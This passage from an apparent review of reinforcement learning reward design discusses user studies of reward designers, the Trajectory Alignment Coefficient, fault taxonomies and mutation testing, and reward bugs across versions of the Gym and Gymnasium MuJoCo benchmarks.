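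The distance to the food also affects whether a reward function is valid. P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], under which staying at the water averages 0.45. Fetching food averages 0.62 if it is three steps away but only 0.38 if it is nine steps away. This agrees with the value iteration results, in which P23's function was valid when food and water were in adjacent corners and invalid when they were in opposite ones. P23 was one of the few who had seen the danger, warning that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty might "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". The submitted function still gives 0.5 for exactly that state, and P23 would have needed the arithmetic to know how large a reward was safe.

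The notebook may have encouraged this mistake, because requiring one number per state makes people more likely to score states. But the driving papers contain similar errors in reward functions of a different form. In Liang and colleagues' function, for example, two steps of driving more than offset the collision penalty. Booth and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Knox and Stone, in which non-experts who trained agents by giving rewards themselves were similarly short-sighted.

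### Better reward functions that designers discarded

To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward function each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as overfitting if any discarded function beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger under any of the three algorithms. They considered only the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) met this definition.

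P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored about 138,000 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored about 1,000. Scale may explain much of this difference, because neural networks can be harder to train on very large rewards. Dividing P20's final function by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1] without changing the best policy.

The 68% is probably too high. Training lasted 5,000 runs, so the threshold of 20,000 amounts to only four steps per run. The average participant discarded about three functions, each tested with three algorithms, so there were roughly nine chances to exceed the threshold by luck. Scores averaged over ten agents are noisy, as the earlier experiments showed. When Booth and colleagues instead compared averages over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had discarded a better function.

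The test also leaves out the algorithm and settings that each participant submitted. A participant may have chosen a function because it worked best with their own setup, and the bonus gave them an incentive to do so. The result therefore shows that many designers passed over a reward function that would have worked better for other users, which matters if they publish the one they kept.

### How far the results apply

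Twenty-nine of the 30 participants were students, and some may have known reinforcement learning only from a course. Engineers who design reward functions for a living might make fewer mistakes, and they also have more time. Training on the researchers' computer took about three minutes for a DDQN agent, seven for PPO and eight and a half for A2C, so each participant could complete only a handful of full training runs in the session.

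The simplicity of the task probably made mistakes less likely, since the designers had to choose only four numbers and had an exact measure of success on the screen. A driving reward, by contrast, may have ten terms in different units, and people may disagree about what counts as success. Booth and colleagues point out that their validity check would not work for a task without an agreed metric.

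The 53% failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often professional designers fail on real tasks. Even for similar students on the same task, a sample of 30 leaves a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points. The study is better evidence of how the mistake happens, because the transcripts record the reasoning and anyone can check the resulting functions by calculation.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

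If designers neglect how reward adds up, a tool could do the adding for them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed one called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person first says which run is better in each of a set of pairs. The tool then calculates the returns and measures how often the reward function agrees:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

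P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it is the rank correlation that Booth and colleagues used to compare learning contexts.

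The paper illustrates this with a car that gets a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, a drive with a 10% chance of crashing, has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. It ranks the other five pairs correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

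This example also shows how the coefficient can mislead. It gives every pair the same weight, so a reward function that would send out a car with a one-in-ten chance of crashing still gets 0.67, which sounds respectable. If the person had not ranked the gamble, the score would have been a perfect 1. A designer therefore needs a varied set of runs that includes the dangerous cases. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 varied runs had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200 runs.

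The coefficient has a practical advantage over comparing raw returns. In tasks that never end, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves it unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged, as long as the two runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 self-described reinforcement learning practitioners, all with research experience. Each session lasted about 90 minutes. Participants saw a ranking of 12 Hungry Thirsty runs, supposedly from an expert, and chose which of two ready-made reward functions fitted it better. Each participant made four such choices under each of three conditions.

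| Measure | Reward functions only | With the coefficient | With the coefficient and a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better function | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 11 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time saving was not. The times also exclude the work of ranking the runs. Three participants chose correctly every time without help, while just over half did no better than guessing.

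Participants' results without help support Booth and colleagues' explanation. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse function gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one did not. Agents trained on those 11 functions averaged fewer than two steps without hunger per run. Participants could have answered nearly every question correctly by checking whether that reward was positive, but they got only 65% right by reading the functions.

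The result with help is less impressive than it looks. The researchers generated the ranking of runs from the task metric instead of asking an expert, and they used the same metric to decide which function was better, so participants mostly needed to pick the function with the higher score. With a real expert, whose judgements might be inconsistent, the coefficient would be a less reliable guide.

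### Tuning eight weights from scratch

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) made the task more realistic. Eleven practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates tuned the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing. The weights cover distance to the landing pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, the use of two kinds of engine, crashes and safe landings. This time the preferences came from one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips.

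All participants could see the returns of both runs in each pair. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change, and five did not. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward function. On average, these agents landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. Average workload was 2.81 with the coefficient and 4.07 without it. The work was still laborious, with an average of 44 adjustments in the first group and 50 in the second.

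The individual results make the difference in landings look less certain. The table sorts the 11 final reward functions by coefficient. The researchers also calculated this coefficient for participants who had not seen it.

| Coefficient | Participant saw it | Landed on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
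| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

One participant accounts for all the successful landings in the group without the coefficient. The paper reports a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.042, in a one-sided test for improvement). But agents landed on the pad more than half the time for four of the six participants with the coefficient and one of the five without it, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the coefficient about one time in six.

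The coefficient was useful for finding gross errors. The three reward functions with the lowest coefficients each have a weight with the wrong sign. One adds 20 points for a crash, and the other two reward the lander for moving away from the pad. The designer of one of the three submitted it despite having the coefficient on screen. The coefficient was a poor guide in the middle of the range, where a reward function with 0.62 always led to a landing on the pad and one with 0.68 never did.

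Only one participant chose a sparse reward, giving 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Agents trained with it reached the pad in 17% of tests. Most of the successful designers in this task relied on shaping, although it was unnecessary in Hungry Thirsty. The habit of shaping that Booth and colleagues observed may therefore come from experience with harder tasks.

Muslimani and colleagues also had a program choose the weights that best fitted the 148 preferences. Agents trained with its reward functions landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained with the ones people tuned using the coefficient. Agents trained with the default reward, written by the environment's original designers, landed there 100% of the time.

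### Other work on helping designers

Nobody else in machine learning seems to have published a study that observed or interviewed reward designers between 2024 and 2026, though researchers in human–computer interaction may have done so. Recent work has focused on guiding or replacing designers. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a person's stated objectives, selects reward terms that cover them without redundancy, and narrows the weights by asking which outcomes the person prefers. It is meant as a step towards a tool for people without training in reinforcement learning.

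In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), language models play both a stakeholder and a facilitator, who questions the stakeholder about the task and turns the answers into code. The stakeholder also has to estimate the smallest and largest total each reward term could reach over a whole run. A human designer could make the same estimates before training anything. For P25, doing so would have meant noticing that 0.3 per step can add up to 60 over a 200-step run without the agent ever eating.

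## Fault taxonomies built from bug reports

Booth and colleagues watched people design rewards for a small task in a one-hour session. Software engineering researchers instead study mistakes that programmers made in their own projects and discussed in public. They collect forum questions and bug reports, work out what went wrong, and group the causes into a *fault taxonomy*. Of two such taxonomies for reinforcement learning, one has no category for the reward function, and the other has one that contains almost a third of its recorded faults.

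### From forum posts to fault types

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) made the first attempt at such a taxonomy in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*. They searched Stack Overflow for posts tagged with "reinforcement-learning" or the name of one of four software frameworks. Of the 2,072 posts they found, they kept the 329 in which the person asking had accepted an answer, because this meant somebody had confirmed the cause. They added 432 closed issues from the frameworks' GitHub pages, for a total of 761 posts and issues.

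Two of the researchers read every artifact and labelled the fault in their own words. They dropped an artifact if it didn't involve fixing a bug, if the bug was in the framework itself or was a general programming error, or if they couldn't tell what had caused it. The rest of the team commented on the labels, grouped similar ones, and settled disagreements in a meeting. The team found 47 user-reported bugs and ended up with 27 labelled faults of 11 types, all specific to reinforcement learning with neural networks.

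Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used a larger collection of 2,787 items in *µPRL*. They focused on developers who apply a reliable learning algorithm from a library to an engineering problem. In their view, the earlier taxonomy mainly covers mistakes that people make when they write an algorithm from scratch. They collected 1,120 issues, code changes and related discussions from 43 GitHub projects that use Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of algorithms, and 1,667 posts from Stack Overflow and two sister sites.

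Two of five researchers labelled each artifact. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.546 before they discussed their differences and 0.926 afterwards. Before the discussion, two informed readers often named different causes for the same problem, and alpha was below 0.667, the level under which Krippendorff recommends rejecting data. The higher value afterwards shows only that the researchers could reach a consensus.

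Both teams discarded most of the artifacts they collected. Nikanjam and colleagues' 27 faults equal 3.5% of their artifacts, and the 112 faults in *µPRL* equal 4%.

### Eleven fault types, none of them about rewards

To check their taxonomy, Nikanjam and colleagues emailed 210 people who had contributed to reinforcement learning projects or answered questions about them. Nineteen replied and said which of the 11 fault types they had encountered.

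| Group | Fault types | Respondents who had met each type |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with the environment | Not advancing the environment by a step; missing the end of a run; not resetting or closing the environment | 37%, 58%, 63% |
| Exploring | No exploration; a poor exploration rate | 89%, 89% |
| Updating the neural networks | Wrong update rule; poor update frequency; wrong network update; wrong gradients | 89%, 84%, 84%, 68% |
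| Output layer | Wrong output; wrong activation function | 47%, 58% |

None of the four groups concerns the reward function. The fault type closest to the problem specification is missing the end of a run, which happens when a program detects a termination condition wrongly or not at all.

Respondents could also name faults missing from the list. Three wrote about how to define the problem, including its evaluation metrics and reward function. One mentioned "defining reward systems for new environments". Nikanjam and colleagues set these remarks aside as not directly related to faults in programs.

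That decision makes sense if a fault means that the code doesn't do what its author wrote it to do, because a program that correctly computes a badly chosen reward then has no fault. But some of the same researchers later defined a fault as a defect that makes the results differ from what the developer expected. By that definition, P25's reward function in Hungry Thirsty was faulty, because P25 expected the agent to eat, but the best policy was to stay at the water.

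The people in the sample may also have had few chances to make reward mistakes, because programmers who write a learning algorithm from scratch usually test it on a standard benchmark, which comes with its own reward function.

### What DRLinter can detect

Nikanjam and colleagues turned their taxonomy into DRLinter, a tool that looks for faults in source code without running it. It works in four steps:

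1. It parses the program and extracts its main parts.
2. It builds a graph in which nodes stand for parts such as the environment, the neural network and the exploration method.
3. It applies a set of rules, each of which looks for a missing node, a missing connection or a wrong value.
4. It reports every match as a possible fault.

One rule, for example, flags programs that set up an environment but never advance it by a step. The tool handles only programs that use DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) and two particular libraries.

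DRLinter found the faults in all 15 programs into which the researchers had inserted them. This is a weak test, because they modelled the inserted faults on the same cases that had shaped the taxonomy. On six real programs, DRLinter found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. These six also came from the posts behind the taxonomy, so the result doesn't show how well the tool would work on unfamiliar code. One of the faults it missed was an unsuitable activation function inside a neural network, a detail that the graph leaves out.

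The graph also leaves out how the reward is calculated, showing only that it passes from the environment to the neural network. DRLinter can therefore detect that a program never collects its reward, but not that the reward is a bad one. *CARLA*'s driving reward, which has a low collision penalty, would not trigger any of DRLinter's rules. The program into which the researchers inserted faults had no reward code to inspect, because its agent balanced a pole on a cart, a standard benchmark whose reward function is in the library.

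### Thirty-five reward faults

*µPRL* reports 48 fault types in its text, but its diagram shows 45. The diagram also shows how often each type occurred, and 35 of the 112 recorded faults (31%) fall under the reward function.

| Reward fault | Forum posts | GitHub | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal reward function | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Missing reward scaling | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Suboptimal discount factor | 6 | 1 | 7 |
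| Shaping potential not zero at the final step | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sparse reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward not defined for all behaviour | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unnecessary reward normalisation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward modified after observations were normalised | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A suboptimal reward function is the most common fault in the taxonomy, with more than twice as many cases as any other type. Thomas and colleagues illustrate it with a four-legged robot whose reward combines terms for forward and turning speed with penalties for vibration and energy use. Developers find it hard to set the weights on these terms by hand. The category is broad and could include both a reward function that ranks a crash above staying parked and one that ranks every run correctly but makes learning slow.

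*Sparse reward* counts as a fault because some agents learn badly or not at all when rewarded only at the end of a run. In these cases, the fault lies in the combination of reward and algorithm. For example, the one sparse reward that a participant wrote for Lunar Lander described the task reasonably well, but agents trained with it seldom reached the pad.

A reward is *not defined for all behaviour* if it does not cover some of the runs an agent could produce. For example, a driving reward based on the distance to the nearest vehicle needs a value for an empty road. Wang and colleagues' code had default values for this case. Without them, a program might crash or silently reuse an old measurement.

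The two cases of a non-zero final potential break the rule that the potential must be zero wherever a run can end, so an auditor can identify this fault without knowing what the designer wanted.

Scaling faults mostly affect learning, not which policy is best. Clipping, which Thomas and colleagues mention as an alternative to scaling in some environments, is riskier because it can change which policy is best. If software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a penalty of 10 for a collision and a penalty of 1 for harsh braking become equal, and the agent has no reason to brake harshly to avoid a collision.

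The discount factor can affect both learning and the task itself. In one forum post, a developer reported that the loss, a measure of the neural network's error, kept increasing, and the accepted answer attributed this to a discount factor of 1. The planner in *LeTS-Drive* also used 1, which suited a drive with a definite end. A bug report that records only a change to the discount factor therefore doesn't show whether the old value defined the wrong task or only made learning harder.

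Roughly ten of the 35 reward faults involve scaling or sparse rewards, which mainly affect how easily an agent learns. The other 25 could include rewards that describe the wrong task, but the counts don't show how many. In the driving audit, most of the flaws were ones where the reward described the wrong task.

The taxonomy lists eight faults in the problem specification under other headings. Six concern how programs signal or check the end of a run, including confusion between a time-out and a real ending. One developer used variable-length runs where a fixed length was more suitable, and another chose a poor frame-skip setting, which determines how much simulated time passes between decisions. Counting these eight, 43 of the 112 faults (38%) are in the problem specification.

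Thomas and colleagues started with the earlier taxonomy's labels and added new ones when none fit. None of the eight reward faults is on the list of 11. The difference in populations probably explains much of this, because developers who apply a ready-made algorithm to their own problem usually have to write the reward function themselves.

### Planting faults in the reward

Software engineers also use *mutation testing*, deliberately inserting faults to check whether their tests catch them. Each kind of change is a *mutation operator*. Thomas and colleagues derived 15 operators from their taxonomy and implemented eight in a tool. The seven they left out include the two that would alter the reward itself.

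The obstacle is probably practical. A tool can change the discount factor in almost any program because it is a single number with a standard name. To give a reward function poor weights or make it sparse, the tool would have to find the lines that compute the reward, which differ between environments and are often inside a library. It would then have to identify which terms measure success and which only guide the agent.

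An earlier tool avoids this difficulty by changing rewards after the environment has computed them. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, defined 11 operators, of which these change the reward that the agent receives:

- *Reward noise* adds a random number to the true reward.
- *Mangled* and *random* replace the reward and the next state with ones that don't belong to the agent's action.
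- *Repeat* gives the agent the previous step's reward again.
- *No reverse* puts a series of rewards in the wrong order, so that the agent credits the wrong actions.

These operators imitate faulty sensors and mistakes in the learning algorithm, but not a designer's mistakes. Noise that averages zero, for example, slows learning but leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. But a designer who sets the collision penalty too low may change which policy is best, and the agent is then trained on the wrong task even though the reward signal has no noise.

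Reward mutations also complicate measurement. Tambon and colleagues decide whether a test has caught a fault by comparing the rewards of normal agents with those of agents trained on the faulty version. If the fault is in the reward function, the comparison has to use the original function or a separate task metric, because an agent that scores well on the faulty function may have learned the wrong task. Even a test suite that catches every fault these tools insert could therefore miss a reward function that gives a higher reward for crashing than for staying parked.

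### Rewards among developers' difficulties

Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, studied anything that developers found hard, including concepts they didn't understand and difficulties that never turned into bugs. They started with 927 Stack Overflow posts with accepted answers, removed 57 irrelevant ones, and sorted the remaining 870 into 21 challenges. They then asked 65 practitioners which of these challenges they had faced.

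Problems with rewards were the most common in the survey. 86% of respondents had met them, compared with 83% for the environment and 80% for the algorithm's settings. Of those who had met reward problems, 68% called them major or critical, and 44% said solving them took a lot of effort.

In the forum posts, by contrast, questions about basic concepts are the largest group, at 28.6%, followed by questions about how to use a library's functions, at 14.8%. Morovati and colleagues attribute the difference to their respondents' experience, since most had worked in the field for at least a year and no longer needed to ask about the basics.

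Their categories also make rewards less visible, because the reward category covers only implementation. One developer, for example, wanted to reward an agent for playing Flappy Bird but didn't know how to tell from the screen whether the bird had scored or died. Questions about how to formulate a reward in principle count as comprehension, and requests for help setting up a whole problem count as design.

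Respondents also seem to report reward problems more often when researchers ask about them directly. When Nikanjam and colleagues left respondents to raise the subject themselves, at most three of 19 (16%) did, whereas 86% said yes when Morovati and colleagues put it on the list. The gap is partly due to wording, because it is easy to agree that rewards have caused some difficulty. The respondents were also a small, self-selected group from a pool of 2,531 email addresses. Still, the gap is a reason not to conclude from the 2021 taxonomy that reward problems are rare.

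Project histories were even less informative than forum posts. Morovati and colleagues searched 100 popular repositories for the words "challenge", "difficult" and "complex", and read 254 of the 746 matches. They found no mention of a difficulty specific to reinforcement learning in the sampled code changes. In the closed issues, users mostly asked how to run the software.

### Code smells

Other researchers look in the code itself for signs of poor design, which programmers call *code smells*. A code smell isn't necessarily a bug, but it makes bugs more likely or harder to find.

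*Detection of Code Smells in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Filip, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, describes an earlier study by Cardozo and colleagues, who examined 24 reinforcement learning projects with eight general measures of code structure. They found 1,090 smells, such as long functions and classes that do too much. Measures like these can show that a reward function is long and tangled, which would make it harder to audit, but not whether its weights make sense.

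Filip looked for smells specific to reinforcement learning. A manual reading of ten projects found 69 cases of 13 kinds. By far the most common, with 31 cases, was a lack of systematic tuning of the algorithm's settings. Three cases involved inconsistent reward calculation, and one involved ignoring rewards or other values returned by the environment. An example of ignored rewards comes from a driving simulator, where a script records the rewards but never uses them. The example is doubtful because the agents in that script act at random, so there is no learner to use the rewards.

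Filip then built a tool to detect smells and ran it on 51 repositories, where it reported 4,872 smells. None of its eight detectors examines how a program calculates the reward, so it would miss the inconsistent calculations found by hand. The tool does list "reward" among the settings that programmers shouldn't write into the code as fixed numbers, so it would flag a line that sets the reward to −10, whether or not −10 is a sensible penalty.

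About a quarter of the reported smells concern missing evaluation. This is indirectly relevant to rewards, since a designer who never evaluates the trained agent separately is unlikely to notice that it earns a high return for the wrong behaviour. But an evaluation that reports only the return under the same reward function would not reveal this either.

### Faults that nobody reports

A bug gets reported only if someone notices that something is wrong. Nikanjam and colleagues list the symptoms of 11 real faulty programs. Seven performed badly, two learned unstably and two produced error messages. Bad performance usually meant a low reward. For example, one agent got stuck at a low score because its developer had forgotten to make it explore.

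A flawed reward function may cause none of these symptoms. Under P25's function, the agent's return rises as it learns to stay at the water, so it appears to be learning well. P25 could discover the mistake only because the researchers also displayed the number of steps without hunger. A developer with no separate task metric and no time to watch the agent would have no reason to ask for help.

The driving rewards are even less likely to lead to a bug report, because most of the trained cars drove acceptably. A preference for crashing over staying parked affects behaviour only when the car can't drive safely, and a researcher may never test that situation.

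The filters that make a taxonomy reliable also tend to remove questions about rewards. Nikanjam and colleagues discarded 84% of their forum posts because nobody had accepted an answer. They read a sample of 207 of these posts and classed 27% as implementation issues, which include requests for help applying reinforcement learning to a specific problem. Like many questions about reward design, these requests often have no single right answer. Thomas and colleagues kept only forum posts that contained code, and they dropped posts with "how" in the title to exclude requests for instructions. The title filter would have excluded a question called "How should I reward a car for parking?"

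The GitHub sample was drawn from code changes whose descriptions contained the word "fix". A developer who raises a crash penalty from 10 to 100 may well call the change tuning, so the search could miss it. Most of the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had refined their rewards by trial and error, and some had closed loopholes, but they had no need to file bug reports for these changes. Neither taxonomy has a separate type for loopholes, although some loopholes may be among the 15 suboptimal reward functions.

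The counts also can't be converted into failure rates, because nobody knows how many reward functions developers wrote without posting about them. Fifteen reports of poor reward functions and two of non-zero final potentials may mean that the first fault is more common, or only that people notice it more often. A non-zero final potential adds an unintended reward or penalty at the end of a run, and a developer who doesn't know that it has to be zero could easily blame the agent's odd behaviour on the learning algorithm.

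## Reward changes across versions of standard benchmarks

Many researchers test their algorithms on a standard benchmark and use its *reference reward*, the reward function that ships with it, instead of writing their own. A flaw in a reference reward can affect every paper that uses the benchmark. Correcting the flaw can also affect these papers, because scores from before and after the correction may not be comparable.

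Benchmark maintainers record reward changes in change logs and argue about them in public issue threads. They usually identify the faulty term and the version that corrected it, so an auditor can often work out how much difference the fault made.

### The Ant reward, term by term

Gym, a library of test environments first released in 2016, and its successor Gymnasium include a set of simulated robots that run on a physics engine called MuJoCo. Farama Foundation estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them. One of these robots is Ant, the four-legged walker whose contact penalty could fall to zero without an error message. It has eight motors and has to move forward. The current version, v5, adds and subtracts four terms at each step:

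| Term | Calculation | Range per step |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy bonus | 1 while the torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre high | 0 or 1 |
| Forward reward | Forward speed in metres per second | No fixed limit |
| Control cost (subtracted) | 0.5 × the sum of the squares of eight torques, each between −1 and 1 | 0 to 4 |
| Contact cost (subtracted) | 0.0005 × the sum of the squares of 78 clipped force and torque readings | 0 to 0.039 |

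A step lasts 0.05 seconds, and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps. An ant that stands still with its motors off earns 1 per step. An ant that runs at 3 metres per second with every torque at half strength earns 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, less any contact cost. Random torques reduce the reward by 1.33 per step on average, which is more than the healthy bonus of 1, so an untrained ant that thrashes without moving forward earns a negative reward on average.

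The contact cost is by far the smallest term, but it has caused most of the recorded problems. It cannot exceed 39 points over a full run, while EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation for a separate implementation of the same tasks, lists a reward threshold of 6,000 for Ant.

### How the contact penalty disappeared

In June 2019, GitHub user pratikac (2019) reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that 84 of the 111 numbers the agent observes stayed at zero while the ant took random actions. Those 84 numbers are contact forces, and they stayed at zero even though the ant was touching the ground.

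Another user traced the zeros to the change log for MuJoCo 2.0. Earlier versions of the simulator called the function that calculates contact forces at every step. Version 2.0 called it only for models with force-related sensors that needed the results. The reward code carried on as before. In outline, it does this:

```
contact_cost = 0.0005 * sum(clip(contact_forces, -1, 1) ** 2)
reward = healthy + forward - control_cost - contact_cost
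```

Under MuJoCo 2.0, `contact_forces` contained only zeros, so the contact penalty was zero too. The same thing happened in Humanoid, a two-legged robot task whose reward also includes a contact penalty.

In November 2019, a maintainer decided to tie the robot tasks to MuJoCo 1.5, the older version of the simulator. This did not settle how to interpret papers that had already used MuJoCo 2.0. One user in the thread thought it was pointless to compare their scores with results from 1.5, but that comparisons between algorithms on the same version were still valid. Another worried that algorithm Y might replace algorithm X as the state of the art by beating it under 2.0, even though X was still better under 1.5.

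For Ant, the missing penalty alone is unlikely to have caused such a reversal, since it would subtract at most 39 points per run. The missing contact-force observations could matter more, because they indicate which feet are on the ground.

The problem persisted after the decision to return to the older version. In February 2022, *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported that every contact force was zero over 10 million random steps with MuJoCo 2.1, the version to which the installation instructions then directed users. With MuJoCo 1.5, a million steps produced contact readings on nine of the ant's 13 body parts, nearly all of which reached the clipping limits of −1 and 1.

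Some users had patched the problem themselves. In *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, one reported that a workaround gave the same rewards as the older software for the same robot state, but that only the exact versions used in a paper could guarantee the same results. Researchers who reported scores on "Ant-v2" may therefore have used the penalty, lost it without noticing, or restored it with a patch.

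Version 4 of the MuJoCo environments, released with Gym 0.24, switched to a new interface between Gym and MuJoCo. It fixed the contact readings in Ant but turned them off by default, and it left Humanoid's contact penalty at zero. Version 5, released in October 2024, restored the contact penalty in both environments.

| Version | Contact cost in Ant | Contact cost in Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| v2 and v3 with MuJoCo 1.5 | Works | Works |
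| v2 and v3 with MuJoCo 2.0 or later | Always 0 | Always 0 |
| v4, default settings | Left out | Always 0 |
| v4 with contact forces switched on | Works | No such setting |
| v5 | Works | Works |

Humanoid's penalty was therefore missing from up-to-date installations for more than five years. It could also be much larger than Ant's. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page gives a weight of only 0.0000005, but the code doesn't clip the individual forces first. According to the page's list of settings, the limit on the whole term is 10 per step, twice the bonus for staying upright. (The formula on the same page applies the limit before the weight, which would cap the penalty at 0.000005 per step. That is probably a slip, because such a penalty would be pointless.)

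### An experiment that changed two things at once

Ant v4 left out contact forces by default because developers had compared agents trained with and without them and found that the forces seemed to make performance worse. Gym's documentation cited this finding as a reason for the default.

A contributor, Andreas Kallinteris, later objected that the two groups of agents had been trained on different reward functions. According to a surviving copy of the thread, Lightrun's *[Bug Report] MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a single setting, `use_contact_forces`, controlled both whether the agent observed the forces and whether the reward included the penalty for them. Agents with the setting on would have had a lower return even if they had moved in the same way. In December 2022, one of the maintainers agreed that the original justification was wrong and offered to run new experiments.

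With the default limits, the penalty can directly subtract at most 39 points from a run's score. If the agents with contact forces originally scored hundreds of points lower, most of the gap must have come from the way they learned, and the extra observations may well have caused it after all. Because the experiment changed the observations and the reward together, it could not separate their effects.

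A proper test would compare all four combinations of observing the forces or not and penalising them or not. Version 5 makes this easy because it replaces the single setting with separate settings for the observations and the penalty weight.

The maintainers first hoped to deal with the problem by adding a note to the documentation instead of releasing a new version. For almost two years after they accepted the objection, Ant-v4's default reward still omitted the penalty.

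### A bonus for falling over

Until v5, Ant and Humanoid gave the robot the healthy bonus at every step, even when it was unhealthy. By default, a run ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the error added at most one extra bonus at the end of a run, worth 1 point in Ant and 5 in Humanoid. A well-trained robot that stayed upright for all 1,000 steps never received the extra bonus.

The correction matters more early in training. A Humanoid that falls on its twentieth step used to collect 100 points in bonuses and now collects 95. More importantly, it loses those 5 points on the step when it falls. Before the correction, that step earned the same bonus as any other, so the agent could learn that falling was bad only by estimating the rewards it would miss afterwards, and those estimates are poor at the start of training. The Farama Foundation reports that agents learn faster with the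 corrected reward.

CartPole, a much simpler task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, has the same quirk. The agent earns 1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls too far. This time the maintainers left the default reward unchanged, which keeps new results comparable with earlier ones. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, they instead added an optional setting in 2024 under which the step that ends in failure no longer earns 1, so "CartPole-v1" can now refer to two reward functions.

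### A distance measured before the robot moved

Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip close to a target. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, minus a cost for effort. Until v5, as Farama Foundation's *Reacher* page records, the code measured the distance before it simulated the robot's movement:

```
# before v5
d = distance(fingertip, target)
simulate(action)
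reward = -d - effort_cost(action)

# v5
simulate(action)
d = distance(fingertip, target)
reward = -d - effort_cost(action)
```

Suppose d₀ is the starting distance and d₁ to d₅₀ are the distances after each of the 50 steps in a run. Without discounting, the old code subtracted d₀ + d₁ + … + d₄₉ and the new code subtracts d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀. Both sums include d₁ to d₄₉, so the return changes by d₀ − d₅₀. An arm that moves the same way as before and ends on the target scores higher in v5 by its starting distance.

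The best behaviour hardly changes either. Under the old code, each movement affected the distance reward one step later, so a discount factor of 0.99 made distance count 1% less relative to effort. On the last step, the best action was to do nothing, because no reward for moving closer could follow. The best behaviour would have been very different only with a very low discount factor, such as γ = 0, where the old reward gave the agent no reason to move.

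The Farama Foundation's *Pusher* page records the same fault in another robot-arm environment, where the arm has to push an object to a goal. The fault affected two reward terms: the object's distance from the goal and the fingertip's distance from the object.

### A goal that moved too soon

An error in the order of operations did far more damage in AntMaze, where the ant has to find its way through a maze to a goal. In one mode, called a continuing task, reaching the goal does not end the run. The environment picks a new goal, and the ant sets off again. Until September 2023, the code handled an arrival like this:

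1. The ant moves and reaches the goal.
2. The environment picks a new goal somewhere else.
3. The reward code compares the ant's position with the new goal, finds that the ant is not there, and gives it 0.

An earlier version of the ant task moved the goal before calculating the reward, so the reward was zero for the whole run whether or not the ant reached its goals. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics library list the correction, which calculates the reward first. The maintainers raised the task's version number to v4.

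The reward in this task was sparse, so an agent that never reaches the goal also earns exactly zero. The graph shows the same flat line either way, and a researcher could easily blame the learning algorithm instead of the reward function. The same release also added a separate record of success, which distinguishes the two cases.

Users can now also keep the goal in place after the ant arrives, and the ant then collects reward for as long as it stays nearby. The best policy is then to reach the goal and stop, whereas a moving goal requires the ant to keep travelling. Both settings belong to the same version of the task.

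### Mistakes in logs and documentation

Several corrections in v5 concern the figures an auditor would use to check the reward. The software returns each reward term separately as well as the total. In Ant, the value labelled as the control cost sometimes contained the contact cost instead. In Pusher, the software reported the effort penalty before multiplying it by its weight of 0.1, so the logged penalty was ten times the one the agent received. Someone who used these logs to rebalance the terms would have greatly overestimated the effect of effort on the reward.

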